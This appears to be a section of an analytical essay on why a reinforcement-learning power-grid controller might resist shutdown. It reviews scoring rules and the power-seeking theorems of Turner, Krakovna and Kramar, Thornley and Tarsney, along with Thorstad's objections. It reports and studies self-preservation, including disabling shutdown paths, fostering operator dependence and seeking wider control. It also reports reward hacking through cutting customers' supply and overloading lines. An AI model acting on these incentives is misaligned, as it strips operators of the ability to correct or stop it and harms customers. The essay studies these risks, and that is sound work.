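| Scoring rule | Fallback costs $34,000 an hour | Fallback costs $32,000 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Continued scoring | +$99,500 | 0 |
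| Savings that stop | +$895,000 | +$895,000 |
| Costs that stop | −$1,592,000 | −$1,592,000 |
| One hour at a time | 0 | 0 |

Costs that stop and savings that stop differ only by a constant $50,000 in each hour's reward. The constant doesn't affect how the controller should run the power stations, because the controller gets the same $50,000 whichever ones it uses. But it gets the $50,000 only for hours when it is on, so the constant reverses its incentive about shutdown. With continued scoring, the constant would also apply after shutdown, so it wouldn't change the controller's incentives.

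Martin and colleagues proved this reversal for an ideal agent that knows exactly how its environment works. They define death as receiving no more observations and taking no more actions, and show that the agent treats death as a state that gives zero reward forever. If rewards can't be negative, the agent avoids any action that leads to certain immediate death, provided it has an alternative worth more than zero. If all rewards are negative and a fatal action is available, it takes one. Shifting rewards that range from 0 to 1 so that they range from −1 to 0 is enough to switch the agent from avoiding fatal actions to taking them.

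People who train grid controllers already know about this problem from dealing with blackouts. A simulated run usually ends when the grid collapses. Anguiano-Batanero, Fernández and Barbero (2025), in *Graph-Enhanced Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Agents for Efficient Power Grid Topological Control*, warn that an agent with mostly negative rewards might learn to crash the grid early to avoid further penalties. They chose a reward that is nearly always positive. Except in special cases, it equals the share of generated power that reaches customers, so an agent whose grid loses 5% earns 0.95 at each step.

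That solves their problem, but it also makes the length of the run far more important than its efficiency. The formula has no term for survival, but it rewards survival by giving a score of zero after the run ends. If such a simulation included an operator with an off switch, and using the switch ended the scoring, then with γ = 0.99 and h = 0.01, cutting losses from 5% to 3% would add about 1 point in total, while removing the off switch would add about 47.

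Henry and Ernst (2021), in *Gym-ANM*, a set of simulated local grids for training controllers, kept the negative rewards and added a penalty for collapse. Their reward is minus the energy lost, minus a penalty for breaking limits on voltage and line loading, capped at 100 in either direction. *Optimizing Energy Management of Smart Grid using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the same basic formula. If the grid collapses in Henry and Ernst's simulation, the agent receives −100/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. This is as bad as getting the worst possible reward at every future step. With their γ of 0.995, it comes to −20,000, while losing 1 unit of energy at every step forever would give a discounted total of only −200.

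A large penalty makes sense for a grid collapse, but not for an operator shutting down the agent while the grid keeps supplying power. Simulation software often has only one signal for "the run is over", though, and a programmer could easily use it for both. The penalty that stopped the agent from crashing the grid would then also give it a very strong incentive to prevent people from switching it off.

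Other scoring rules for simulated grids raise the same difficulty. According to the survey *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), designers usually subtract points when a run ends in failure, and some add a bonus for reaching the end. In a 2019 contest described in *Learning to run a power network challenge for training topology controllers* (2019), a cascading failure cancelled the score for the whole scenario. If a shutdown also cancelled the score, the controller would lose all the points it had already earned, so it would have more to lose the longer it had been running.

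The 2022 edition of the contest came closer to continued scoring. Its score, described by Serré, Boguslawski and colleagues (2022) in *Reinforcement learning for Energies of the future and carbon neutrality*, counted the cost of lost energy and of the agent's actions. If the grid failed, it added the market price of all the electricity left to supply. Contestants could train on any reward, so this score only ranked the finished agents. The score suits a real blackout but would exaggerate the harm from a shutdown with a working fallback. At $50 per megawatt-hour, it would charge the invented city $50,000 for each hour after a shutdown, instead of the $34,000 that the fallback costs. The controller's apparent advantage would rise from $2,000 an hour to $18,000.

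Scoring the controller one hour at a time removes any reason for it to plan against a future shutdown, but doesn't protect the shutdown path. If the staff who can run the grid by hand cost $300 an hour and the controller can cancel their shift, it would do so simply to save $300 in the present hour, and that would remove the path.

Other versions fall in between. In Pan, Liu and colleagues' *PowerZooJax* (2026), a set of simulated power-system tasks, each run lasts 24 hours. If each day is a separate task, preventing a shutdown can be worth at most one day's advantage, or $48,000 in the invented city. Whether a controller trained on separate days would still treat them as separate in a real control room depends on its disposition, which the formula doesn't specify.

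### What dependence is worth

Operational entanglement makes people reluctant to use a shutdown switch that still works. Suppose it lowers h from 0.01 to 0.001, while the controller's hourly advantage stays the same. With γ = 0.99, V rises from 50.25 to 90.99. That increase is about 82% of the gain from removing the shutdown path entirely. Weaker entanglement that only halved h would give about a third of the full gain.

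Dependence can even score higher than disabling a switch, because disabling it might fail and the company might respond by shutting the controller down at once. If neither option otherwise lowers the score, dependence has the higher expected value whenever the chance of this shutdown is above 9%. Dependence also needn't break any rule, since the controller could take on one more useful task at a time, each with the company's approval.

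The calculation changes if dependence makes the fallback worse, as it often would. With continued scoring, the controller's total includes the fallback's costs, so a neglected fallback lowers the score in every hour after a shutdown. Before any neglect, with the fallback costing $2,000 an hour more than the controller and h at 0.01, the expected extra cost from shutdowns is about $99,500. If neglect lowers h to 0.001, it improves the controller's score only if the neglected fallback costs less than about $11,000 an hour more than the controller. The controller would therefore gain from neglect if the difference were $9,000, but at $18,000 it would have an incentive to keep the old software working and the staff in practice.

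An objective that counts savings only until the controller is switched off provides no such restraint. The score excludes the fallback system's costs, so the controller loses nothing when the fallback deteriorates, and it gains from any reluctance among operators to switch it off.

None of this shows that a controller would try to make people dependent on it. h falls by the same amount when a company, rather than the controller, creates the dependence.

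### What a wider scope of control is worth

The value of more equipment is easiest to see with losses. Suppose a current of 100 amperes reaches a district over two lines, with resistances of 1 ohm and 3 ohms. A line turns power into heat at a rate of I²R, the square of the current times the resistance. On an alternating-current grid, how the current divides depends largely on the magnetic fields around the wires, and on these two lines it happens to divide equally. The loss is

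50² × 1 + 50² × 3 = 10,000 watts.

Suppose the controller also has a device that can shift current from one line to the other, such as a phase-shifting transformer. The best split sends 75 amperes over the 1-ohm line and 25 over the other, which cuts the loss to 7,500 watts. At that point, moving a little more current in either direction would add as much heat on one line as it saved on the other.

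A neighbouring operator has another 3-ohm line, which stands idle. If the controller can use that too, the best split is 60, 20 and 20 amperes, and the loss falls to 6,000 watts. Adding a line can't make the best result worse as long as unused options are free, because the controller could always leave the new line idle and lose 7,500 watts as before. The gains shrink, however:

| Extra 3-ohm lines | Lowest possible loss | Saved by the latest line |
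|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7,500 W | – |
| 1 | 6,000 W | 1,500 W |
| 2 | 5,000 W | 1,000 W |
| 3 | 4,286 W | 714 W |
| 4 | 3,750 W | 536 W |

At $50 per megawatt-hour, 1,500 watts costs 7.5 cents an hour. But losses grow with the square of the current, so at 1,000 amperes each figure is 100 times larger, and the first extra line saves $7.50 an hour.

Suppose the contract for each line costs a one-time payment of $400. With γ = 0.99, the first extra line is worth about $740 in future savings, the second $495 and the third $354, so the controller has an incentive to get only two. With γ = 0.9999, the same calculation gives 57 lines. If the lines are free, perhaps because the controller can take them without paying, each one still saves a little, so in this simple model the controller always has an incentive to get another.

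Real grids have other limits. There may be only one neighbouring line, and the neighbour probably keeps it idle in case another line fails. Using it would save the controller power but leave the neighbour with less protection, which the controller's score does not account for.

A different definition of efficiency can also change the controller's incentives. In the invented city, a controller scored on dollars has an incentive to get more hydro power through the long line. If its score counted only the power lost on that line, its best plan would be to run the gas plant at its full 1,000 megawatts and leave the line empty. This would cost $50,000 an hour, but that wouldn't affect the score. This controller would have no use for the neighbour's switch, which the cost-cutting controller might try to take over. But if a fuel shortage could force it to use the line again, it might have an incentive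 to gain influence over the gas pipeline.

### When better-equipped operators do worse

Giving a single controller more options can't worsen the best result it could achieve, but the actual result can still be worse if it chooses badly. On most grids, the result also depends on several companies whose decisions affect one another. In *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game*, an exploratory working paper from the research organisation RAND, Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues (2025) simulated a grid on which more AI could lower overall efficiency.

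The players in their model are power generators, which choose how much to produce, and load aggregators, which choose how much demand to take on for their customers. Each has its own costs or benefits, and all of them lose when total production and consumption don't match. In each round, one randomly chosen player revises its decision, usually picking a good option but occasionally a poor one. Players with AI can consider every available option, while the others consider only small changes to their current choice.

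Tapia and colleagues ran the model 50 times for each level of AI use, with 1,000 rounds in each run. With three AI users among the generators and three among the aggregators, the grid reached the best outcome quickly and was fairly stable there. With six or more in each group, it reached that outcome faster, but more runs then moved towards a much worse one.

Rare mistakes caused the trouble. When a player without AI chose badly, the error was small and the next players could make up for it. An AI user could jump to any level of production or demand, and the others often couldn't compensate for a large jump. Tapia and colleagues also tried giving AI users faster decisions, more reliable communications or a better chance of picking the best option, but none of these caused the same slide.

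The model is of little use for understanding a controller that seeks power, because the players in it only set production or demand. It is also weak evidence about real grids. Tapia and colleagues couldn't fully reproduce the results of the earlier model they started from, they tested only one algorithm, and their grid has no lines that can overload. They describe their findings as suggestions for further research.

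Still, in the model, a larger range of actions can be a disadvantage when mistakes are possible. An efficiency-only controller that accounted for its own occasional mistakes could have a reason to avoid large changes, or even to leave others in control of some equipment. But limits can also lower welfare. When Tapia and colleagues restricted the AI users to small changes, overall welfare settled at about −970,000 on the model's scale, where higher is better. That was better than the bad outcome, which scored about −4.5 million, but worse than the average of about −15,000 in runs with few unrestricted AI users.

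Tapia and colleagues add that a central authority might recover the lost welfare by getting several players to change their behaviour at once. They see this as a possible remedy for poor coordination, but it would also give a controller scored on the whole grid's efficiency a reason to become that authority, because some savings are available only to whoever can direct everyone's equipment together.

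### High scores from bad service

A controller can also score well by supplying less electricity, which is the simplest way to reduce the cost of supplying a city, though nobody would call it running a grid efficiently. If the controller in the invented city cut off the 400 megawatts of demand that depend on the gas plant, the hourly cost would fall from $32,000 to $12,000, and cutting off everyone would reduce it to zero.

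Pan and colleagues trained a controller that did a mild version of this. It managed a simulated local network with 33 nodes, where it could reduce or postpone demand at six sites, and it was rewarded only for reducing the power lost in the wires. Daily losses fell from 2.89 to 1.94 megawatt-hours. The controller achieved this by cutting about 17 megawatt-hours of demand a day and postponing another 11. Customers got the postponed energy later but never got the 17 megawatt-hours, which was nearly 18 times the loss avoided.

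The controller broke no rules, since the task allowed these cuts up to a limit at each site. Real companies also pay some customers to use less electricity at busy times. The controller almost eliminated the network's voltage problems too. But its reward included no penalty for the electricity that customers didn't get, so nothing in the reward discouraged heavy use of the cuts.

Another of their controllers ran a simulated transmission network with 54 generators and was scored only on operating cost. It ran the network for £1.58 million a day, compared with £2.89 million for a simple rule that switches on the cheapest generators first. Much of this apparent efficiency came from using up the grid's safety margins. The controller overloaded lines in 36% of its half-hour steps, compared with 12% for the simple rule, and kept too little capacity in reserve in 7%. Both problems grew worse during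 training as the cost fell. When Pan and colleagues trained a version with penalties for these violations, it had no reserve shortfalls and overloaded lines in 6% of steps, but it cost £3.50 million a day.

Scoring the controller on the share of generated power that is delivered doesn't solve the problem either, because it can raise that share by cutting off demand. Suppose a grid delivers 1,000 megawatts and loses 50, so about 95.2% of the generated power arrives. If the controller cuts off half the demand, the current halves and the losses fall to a quarter. The grid then delivers 500 megawatts, loses 12.5, and scores about 97.6%.

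The usual fix is to penalise the controller for demand it doesn't meet. *SafeOR-Gym* (2025), another set of training tasks, includes such a penalty in its power-scheduling reward, along with a penalty for having too little reserve. The penalty for unmet demand has to be higher than the cost of the most expensive power the grid might need. With a penalty of $40 per megawatt-hour, the controller in the invented city would still save $10 on every megawatt-hour of gas power it refused to supply. Anguiano-Batanero and colleagues instead gave their agent no action that disconnects a customer, and they ended the run if any demand went unmet.

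Cutting off customers is a separate fault from resisting shutdown. A controller scored one hour at a time would cut them off even if it gained nothing from staying in operation and had no additional equipment. Fixing this fault wouldn't remove the incentive to resist shutdown. With continued scoring, a controller that served every customer perfectly for $32,000 an hour would still gain about $99,500 from removing its shutdown path if the fallback cost $34,000.

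But the faults can make each other worse. A controller that blacked out the whole city would score $34,000 an hour better than a fallback that kept the power on. The company would want to switch it off quickly, so suppose h rises to 0.5. With γ = 0.99, removing the shutdown path would then be worth about $3.3 million, more than thirty times its value to the controller that serves everyone.

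## What the power-seeking theorems prove

Anyone who knows a controller's scoring formula can calculate whether it gains from avoiding shutdown. Most of the power-seeking theorems cover the harder case where nobody knows the controller's goal. They prove that many different goals would favour the same choice, based on which states of the world lead to which others.

### Power as reward within reach

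Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. They use a Markov decision process in which each state has a reward. Because we don't know the real rewards, they imagine drawing them from some probability distribution. The power of a state s is then

power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V*(s) − R(s)].

Here R(s) is the reward for being in state s now, and V*(s) is the highest total discounted reward the agent could collect starting from s. The average is over the distribution of reward functions. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward that the agent gets whatever it does next. The factor (1 − γ)/γ converts the rest into an amount per period, so a steady reward of 0.7 in every later period gives a power of 0.7.

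Suppose an operator is about to permanently shut down the controller in the invented city. If the controller allows this, it enters a state called Off and stays there. If it blocks the shutdown, it enters a state called Mixed, in which it keeps running the city on both hydro and gas power. From the next hour, it can also switch to a state called Gas, which uses gas alone, and back again. We don't know the controller's goal, so we give each state a random reward between 0 and 1 for every hour spent there.

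A controller in Off collects the same reward forever. That reward is one random draw, which averages 1/2, so the power of Off is 1/2. A controller in Mixed can settle in whichever of the two running states has the higher reward. The higher of two draws averages 2/3, so the power of Mixed is 2/3. With three running states it would be 3/4, and with nine it would be 9/10.

These figures depend on the distribution we draw the rewards from. If every goal we thought possible rewarded only being off, the Off state would have the most power. Turner and colleagues therefore needed a comparison that doesn't depend on one distribution, and they got it by swapping rewards between states.

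### Swapping the rewards

Take three different rewards, say 1, 2 and 3 points an hour, and assign them to the three states in every possible order:

| Off | Mixed | Gas | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Shutdown |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Shutdown |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Staying on |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Staying on |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Staying on |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Staying on, if γ is above 0.5 |

The last row depends on γ because the controller must spend an hour in Mixed before it can reach Gas. A patient controller does better by staying on in four of the six orders, while a very impatient controller does better by staying on in only three.

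The general proof pairs each reward function that favours shutdown with one that favours staying on, made by swapping the rewards of Off and Mixed. No two reward functions share a partner, so at least as many favour staying on as favour shutdown. "Most" in the theorem means that, in every family of reward functions that differ only by such swaps, at least as many favour the choice with more options as favour the other.

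The matching requires the options after staying on to include a copy of the options after shutdown, with different states in the same roles. This symmetry holds here because the controller can remain in Mixed forever, just as it could remain in Off. Staying on also gives it the option of Gas.

Complicated environments rarely have such an exact copy. Turner and colleagues need a much weaker condition for an agent that cares only about its average reward over an unlimited future, because only the states where it could settle permanently affect that average. Off is one such state, and an agent that enters it can't reach any of the others, so most reward functions make it optimal to avoid Off. They also show that most reward functions in the video game Pac-Man favour escaping the nearest ghost, although few of these functions resemble the game's own score.

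The result is about permanent shutdown, which could greatly reduce the controller's power. Turner and colleagues prove that if an agent can move between two states in one step, in both directions and with certainty, the agent's power in the two states differs by at most 1 − γ when rewards lie between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, the difference is at most 0.01. A standby mode that the controller could end at any time would therefore barely reduce its power. An overnight shutdown that only the operators can end falls somewhere between these two cases.

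Seeking power isn't always the best way to get reward. In one small environment that Turner and colleagues constructed, one action leads to a state with power 3/4 and another to a state with power 2/3, yet when rewards are drawn at random, the second action is optimal two-thirds of the time. Likewise, taking over the neighbour's substation might give a controller more options, but for most goals the controller might still do better by continuing its work.

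Once we know the objective, only one row of the table applies, and it no longer matters that most of the others favour staying on. Suppose the hourly cost is $32,000 in Mixed and $50,000 in Gas. If the controller's costs stop when it is switched off, Off is worth zero and the first row applies. If the score continues and the fallback costs $34,000 an hour, the third row applies. If the fallback costs $31,000, the first row applies again.

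### Controllers that are not optimal

Theorems about optimal policies don't directly apply to a real grid controller, because no real controller will be optimal. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces optimality with a weaker condition called retargetability. The condition is defined for any decision-making procedure with an adjustable setting, such as the reward function in a training program. The procedure is retargetable from shutdown to staying on if every setting that leads to shutdown can be turned into one that leads to staying on by swapping some of its values.

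The theorems also give a minimum size for the majority. If each setting that leads to shutdown has n partners that lead to staying on, and no two settings share a partner, then at least n times as many settings lead to staying on as to shutdown. With nine running states instead of two, each setting that leads a patient controller to shut down would typically have nine partners, so at least 90% of the settings that favour one choice over the other would favour staying on.

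A procedure that always chooses Off isn't retargetable, because no setting changes its choice. A weak learner may also not be retargetable. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, an early learning algorithm called DQN never leaves the first room, so changing the rewards for swords and keys can't get it to another room. A later algorithm, Go-Explore, explores much further, and Turner and Tadepalli expect that changing its rewards would change where it goes. They speculate that better training methods are generally more retargetable, since people want methods that work for many tasks.

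The same contrast exists on the grid. An ordinary power-flow program will never disable manual mode, whatever fuel prices an engineer enters, because manual mode isn't among the things it can set. A capable agent with access to the company's network might disable manual mode under some objectives and leave it alone under others, so only the agent is retargetable in the way that matters for shutdown.

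In his doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) predicts that most possible formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI an incentive to take over the world. None of the theorems proves this. In their paper, Turner, Smith and others only conjecture that very patient agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. Thorstad objects that avoiding shutdown is a much weaker conclusion than disempowering humanity, and that power in the theorems' sense is just as useful to an agent trying to save whales. Both points are correct, and they limit how much the theorems can support the takeover scenario. They matter less to whether a grid controller would prevent its own shutdown, since it could make itself impossible to switch off without having any goals beyond its own region.

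### Whether the count predicts anything

The result depends heavily on whether rewards attach to actions or to outcomes. Turner and Tadepalli give the example of a player in *Montezuma's Revenge* who has five possible first moves, and we suppose that only climbing down the ladder avoids death. If rewards attach to the moves, at least four times as many reward functions favour one of the other moves as favour climbing down, but if rewards attach to where the player ends up, most favour climbing down. Turner and Tadepalli consider retargetability over outcomes both the worrying kind and the more useful one.

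Thorstad turns this sensitivity into an objection by replacing the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep. The agent can move freely within Dreamland but never leave. If the controller has two running states, Dreamland has ten, and the rewards are random, the best of the twelve states is in Dreamland ten times out of twelve. The same reasoning now predicts that a patient controller will let itself be switched off.

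Thorstad offers a dilemma. If the prediction is right, engineers can solve the problem by building Dreamland. If it is wrong, because a sensible agent would see that all the dream states are much the same, counting states isn't a good guide to the agent's behaviour.

The second answer is surely right for a grid controller. A goal about the cost of electricity doesn't distinguish between sheep, so ten dream states should count as one. This also means that Dreamland is not a practical fix. But anyone who gives this answer has to explain which differences the controller's goal is likely to depend on, and no theorem about swaps can settle that. For goals about the grid, there is at least a reason to count running states separately, because they differ in cost, fuel use and many other things a goal might plausibly be about.

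Thorstad's other objection is that we can't infer what this agent will do from facts about swapped rewards. An agent that values shutdown most will shut down, even if most rearrangements of its values would make it refuse. For example, Thorstad would rather help an old lady across the road than rob her. Swapping the two values would turn him into a robber, but he could not easily have had those values, and giving him more possible crimes to choose from doesn't make him more likely to commit one.

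The best reply is that the count describes the position of designers who can't control exactly which goal they produce, not an agent's psychology. Turner and colleagues concede that designers don't choose reward functions at random and usually try to write a good one, but add that those with bad incentives may be hard to avoid.

A constant of $50,000 an hour in the controller's formula can reverse its incentive to stay on, yet an engineer who tests only how cheaply the controller runs the grid could approve the formula with or without it. This example supports the worry behind the theorem better than the count of shuffled rewards does, because engineers might choose between these two formulas, while nobody would assign grid rewards by shuffling.

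### Goals that fit the training

Even an engineer who writes a perfect reward function may not know what goal the trained controller has learned. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) assume that an agent's learned goal may differ from the reward function used in training. They require only that the agent's behaviour in training would also be optimal for the learned goal. They call the set of all goals that meet this requirement the training-compatible goal set.

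In the video game CoinRun, an agent was rewarded for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the end of the level, so "get the coin" and "get to the end" fit the rewards equally well. When experimenters moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

Suppose engineers train the grid controller in a simulation without an off switch. After an earthquake, it has to run a network unlike any it has seen, and an operator tries to shut it down. Training constrained only the rewards of familiar states. The shutdown state and the emergency running states are all new, so we can swap their rewards and still have a goal that fits the training.

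Suppose the learned goal gives 5 points for shutdown and 1 point for each hour in a certain running state. With a discount factor of γ = 0.5, staying in that state forever is worth 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …, or 2 points, so shutdown is better. Swapping the two rewards makes shutdown worth 1 point and staying in the running state worth 10. Krakovna and Kramar prove that this swap reverses a preference for shutdown for any running state that the controller can keep returning to, provided its discounted number of visits is above 1. If n states qualify, at least n/(n + 1) of the training-compatible goals favour avoiding shutdown, which is 90% for nine states.

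The condition on visits also requires patience. If the controller could first reach a state after 24 hours and then return to it once a day, γ would have to be above about 0.971 for that state to count.

In this model, the controller gets the shutdown reward only once but can collect rewards repeatedly while running. Krakovna and Kramar also assume that no reward is negative. Together, these assumptions are very close to a score in which savings stop at shutdown, so much of the advantage of staying on comes from the assumptions themselves.

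The theorem fits the earthquake much better than a routine shutdown on an ordinary day, because Krakovna and Kramar also assume that the agent can't get back from the new situation to any state it visited in training. A controller that blocked a routine shutdown would go straight back to running the familiar grid. Its training already constrains the rewards of those familiar states, so we can no longer swap those rewards freely.

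The most important assumption is that training is equally likely to produce any goal in the set. Thorstad finds this implausible. He imagines someone who comes across an unattended albino snake. That person has never had to decide whether to steal one, but they have learned what theft is, and having many other bad things they could do with the snake doesn't make them more likely to steal it. He argues that current AI systems also learn general features of situations, so a model that wouldn't steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one. In the same way, it could learn to respect shutdown requests unlike any it has seen before.

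Krakovna and Kramar list equal likelihood among the simplifications they would like others to relax, and the conclusion can still hold if it is relaxed somewhat. Suppose each goal that favours shutdown is k times as likely as each of its n partners. The chance that the learned goal favours avoiding shutdown is then at least n/(n + k). With nine partners, training would have to make the shutdown-favouring goals more than nine times as likely before this minimum fell below half. Thorstad argues that training could easily create a difference that large, and the proof does not rule it out.

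Learning general concepts doesn't necessarily make a controller easier to switch off. A controller that had learned the concept of a cheap grid, but nothing about obedience, could correctly apply that concept to its first shutdown request. If the fallback system cost more to run, the controller would have a reason to refuse. Thorstad is right that a learned goal isn't a random draw, but an efficiency-only controller that applies its learned goal to new situations might be just as worrying as one with a random goal.

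*The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper otherwise favourable to the theorems, accepts that Krakovna and Kramar move the idealisation rather than remove it. Even so, their theorem addresses a better question about a trained controller than the original count does. Training narrows the possible goals but may leave more than one. If only some of the remaining goals favour avoiding shutdown, their relative likelihood matters, and estimating it requires evidence about training.

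### Starting from one agent's preferences

In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) examines what follows from a fully trained agent's preferences, without counting goals. The agent can leave its shutdown button alone, try to prevent anyone from pressing it, or try to get someone to press it. It believes that trying to prevent a press makes one less likely and that trying to cause a press makes one more likely. These actions affect only the chance of a press, not what happens after it.

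If six conditions hold, an agent that prefers the outcome in which its shutdown button stays unpressed will reliably try to prevent a press, and one that prefers to be off will try to cause it. Several of the conditions are ordinary requirements of consistency, such as that the agent's preferences don't run in a circle or change because another option becomes available. The agent also has to plan by predicting its own later choices. A more debatable condition is that it doesn't care whether it has interfered with the button, only about what happens afterwards.

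Thornley applies this only to agents that can affect the button and whose model of the world includes it. He gives the game-playing program MuZero as an example of a system that is safe to switch off because its model doesn't include that possibility. A controller that models only voltages and flows is safe to switch off for the same reason.

For the efficiency-only controller, the theorem leads to the same conclusion as the scoring formula. Thornley's result is more general because the agent doesn't need a numerical score. Designers have to break at least one of the theorem's conditions to be sure that an agent leaves the button alone, and Thornley has since worked on a way of training agents to leave it alone.

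Two further theorems suggest that this is difficult to achieve in useful agents. Agents that discriminate finely enough between outcomes to be useful will often prefer one position of the button to the other. A cost-minimising controller is an extreme case because it is indifferent only if the fallback costs exactly the same. The more patient an agent is, the more it will give up now to influence the button later.

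Suppose interference would cut the chance of a permanent shutdown this hour from 20% to 5%. If scoring continues, γ = 0.99 and there are no later shutdowns, staying on is worth $200,000 to the controller in the invented city, so interference is worth up to $30,000. With γ = 0.5, staying on is worth only $4,000, and interference at most $600.

Thorstad replies that this leaves out the request to shut down. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than not eat it, but drops it when told to. An agent may likewise generally prefer to stay on but prefer to shut down once someone asks. The request could change what the agent believes, because people who want to switch it off may have noticed a danger. The request could also change what the agent prefers, because resisting would then mean ignoring somebody's wishes, and an agent that respects those wishes does care whether it interfered with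 the button.

An efficiency-only controller's score doesn't include anyone's wishes, so knowing that the operator wants it shut down gives it no incentive to comply. The shutdown request might still create an incentive by changing the controller's estimate of what will happen if it stays on. Suppose the request leads the controller to estimate a 10% chance that its plan will cause a $5 million equipment failure that shutdown would prevent. The expected loss of $500,000 is larger than the $200,000 it gains by staying on, so it has an incentive to let the operator switch it off. It has no such incentive if customers bear the loss and the score doesn't include it.

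A controller that had learned during training to give some weight to human requests could behave more like the dog. Thorstad thinks his opponents need to argue that it wouldn't, and they do argue this about trained systems in general.

### When more power is the clear choice

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, looks for a more general truth behind these results. Instead of a Markov decision process with repeated rewards, he uses a finite decision tree, in which an agent's choices and chance events lead to a final outcome. At each point the agent can reach a set of lotteries, each of which is a list of outcomes with their probabilities. Its goal assigns a value to each outcome, and the agent chooses the lottery with the highest expected value.

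Tarsney represents ignorance about the goal by drawing it at random. The draw must treat all outcomes alike, exclude no range of values in advance, and have no chance of producing an agent that values everything equally. He then asks how a random agent would choose between two positions, and distinguishes three strengths of convergence:

- **Weak:** the agent is at least as likely to choose the more powerful position as the other one.
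- **Strict:** it is more likely to choose the more powerful position.
- **Absolute:** it chooses the more powerful position with probability 1.

These must hold however we draw the goals, as long as the draw meets the three conditions.

The strength of the convergence depends on what "more powerful" means. In the simplest sense, one position gives more power than another if it offers all the same lotteries and at least one more. Free use of the neighbour's switch, with nothing else changed, would give the controller more power in this sense. Power of this kind is strictly but not absolutely convergent, because an agent with no use for the extra lotteries might choose either position.

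A more demanding sense of power requires every lottery available in the weaker position to lie in the interior of the stronger position's set. Whatever the agent wants, the stronger position then offers something better than its best lottery in the weaker one, so convergence is absolute. Tarsney suggests that an all-purpose resource such as money or computing power could come close to meeting this requirement. If we also allow outcomes to trade places, as in the earlier theorems, the simpler kind of power becomes only weakly convergent and the demanding kind strictly convergent.

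Gallow has complained that some definitions make power useful by definition. Tarsney admits that his proofs are fairly elementary, but they imply that an agent will accept a small enough chance of a bad outcome for a position that is better in the demanding sense. With some idealisation, his framework also covers survival, because a destroyed agent has only one lottery left, and a surviving agent could normally get the same lottery by doing nothing.

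If the controller is off, the fallback runs the city's grid, but if the controller stays on and does nothing, perhaps nothing does. Staying on therefore includes everything shutdown offers only if the controller can still hand over properly later and loses nothing by waiting. This also partly answers Dreamland, because adding harmless states to the shutdown side doesn't make shutdown the more powerful choice in the inclusion sense if the controller can stay on now and still reach them later on the same terms.

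In most real choices, each option opens some possibilities and closes others. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict what random agents will choose. His example compares the ability to rule out one outcome with the ability to make one outcome more likely.

Suppose the next hour on a grid has four possible outcomes: costs of $26,000, $32,000 or $34,000, or a blackout. In one position, the controller can rule out any one of them, and the other three then have a chance of 1/3 each. In the other position, it can raise the chance of any one to 1/2, and the rest have 1/6 each. The better position depends on what the score charges for a blackout:

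| Charge for a blackout | Expected cost if it can rule one out | Expected cost if it can favour one |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $30,667 | $190,667 |
| Nothing | $19,333 | $15,333 |

If a blackout costs $1 million, the controller does better with the ability to rule out one outcome, which it uses to rule out the blackout. If a blackout costs nothing, it does better with the ability to favour one outcome, which it uses to favour the blackout. Neither ability is simply more powerful than the other, so predicting which one the controller will seek requires some knowledge of its goal.

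The difficulty shrinks as an agent gets closer to absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An agent with that ability can get exactly what it wants, so no position is better for any goal, and nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. Tarsney concludes that convergence is much more informative about agents with a good chance of such power than about agents with many competitors, for which seeking power is risky and closes off other options.

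A grid controller that can set only one region's generators belongs in the second group. Its choices mostly involve trade-offs, which the general theorems rarely settle. A much more capable controller might belong in the first, but we could still use its known objective to calculate how much absolute power would be worth to it. If its score counts only the invented city's bill, and the bill can't fall below zero, absolute power could save at most $32,000 an hour. With γ = 0.99, saving that much every hour, starting from the next hour, is worth about $3.2 million.

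With continued scoring, being switched off would cost the same controller about $198,000. If an attempt at absolute power cost nothing and failure led only to shutdown, the controller would have an incentive to try whenever its chance of winning the whole $3.2 million exceeded about 6%. This threshold is low, even though the prize is limited, because the controller would lose so little by being shut down.

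## What trained systems have been seen to do

Even when a system has an incentive to do something, training may not produce a disposition to do it. Training adjusts a policy in small steps based on what happened in the training runs, so an opportunity that never arose in those runs can't have shaped the policy directly.

### How reward shapes a policy

Many grid controllers learn by a method called proximal policy optimisation, or PPO. Serré and colleagues built one as an example for contestants in the 2022 grid contest. After each action, the training program works out how much better things went than expected, which engineers call the action's advantage:

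advantage = (r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …) − predicted total

The bracket holds the discounted rewards that followed the action until the run ended. The prediction comes from a second neural network, the critic. Suppose the critic predicts that a day of running the invented city will cost $768,000, but the controller charges some batteries at noon and the day costs $760,000. Ignoring discounting, the advantage is +8,000, so the program makes charging at noon slightly more likely in similar conditions.

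The critic is used only during training. The deployed controller turns readings into actions and doesn't need to represent cost. It may be a set of learned responses that kept costs low in the simulator. If one of these is to keep a certain line below 90% of its limit, the controller may keep doing so after a cheaper option appears, much as the CoinRun agent kept running to the end of the level after the coin had been moved.

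Training also reinforces only the actions a policy tries, and early success with one action can keep it from ever trying a better one. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) used reinforcement learning to train small language models on simple games. The models settled on strategies that earned reward early, before discovering the safer ones the games' designers intended. For the same reason, a controller could never try a way of avoiding shutdown that would earn it more reward.

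A large language model's training data includes text about off switches, so the model can also work out by reasoning that a shutdown would interrupt its task, even if it has never tried to prevent one.

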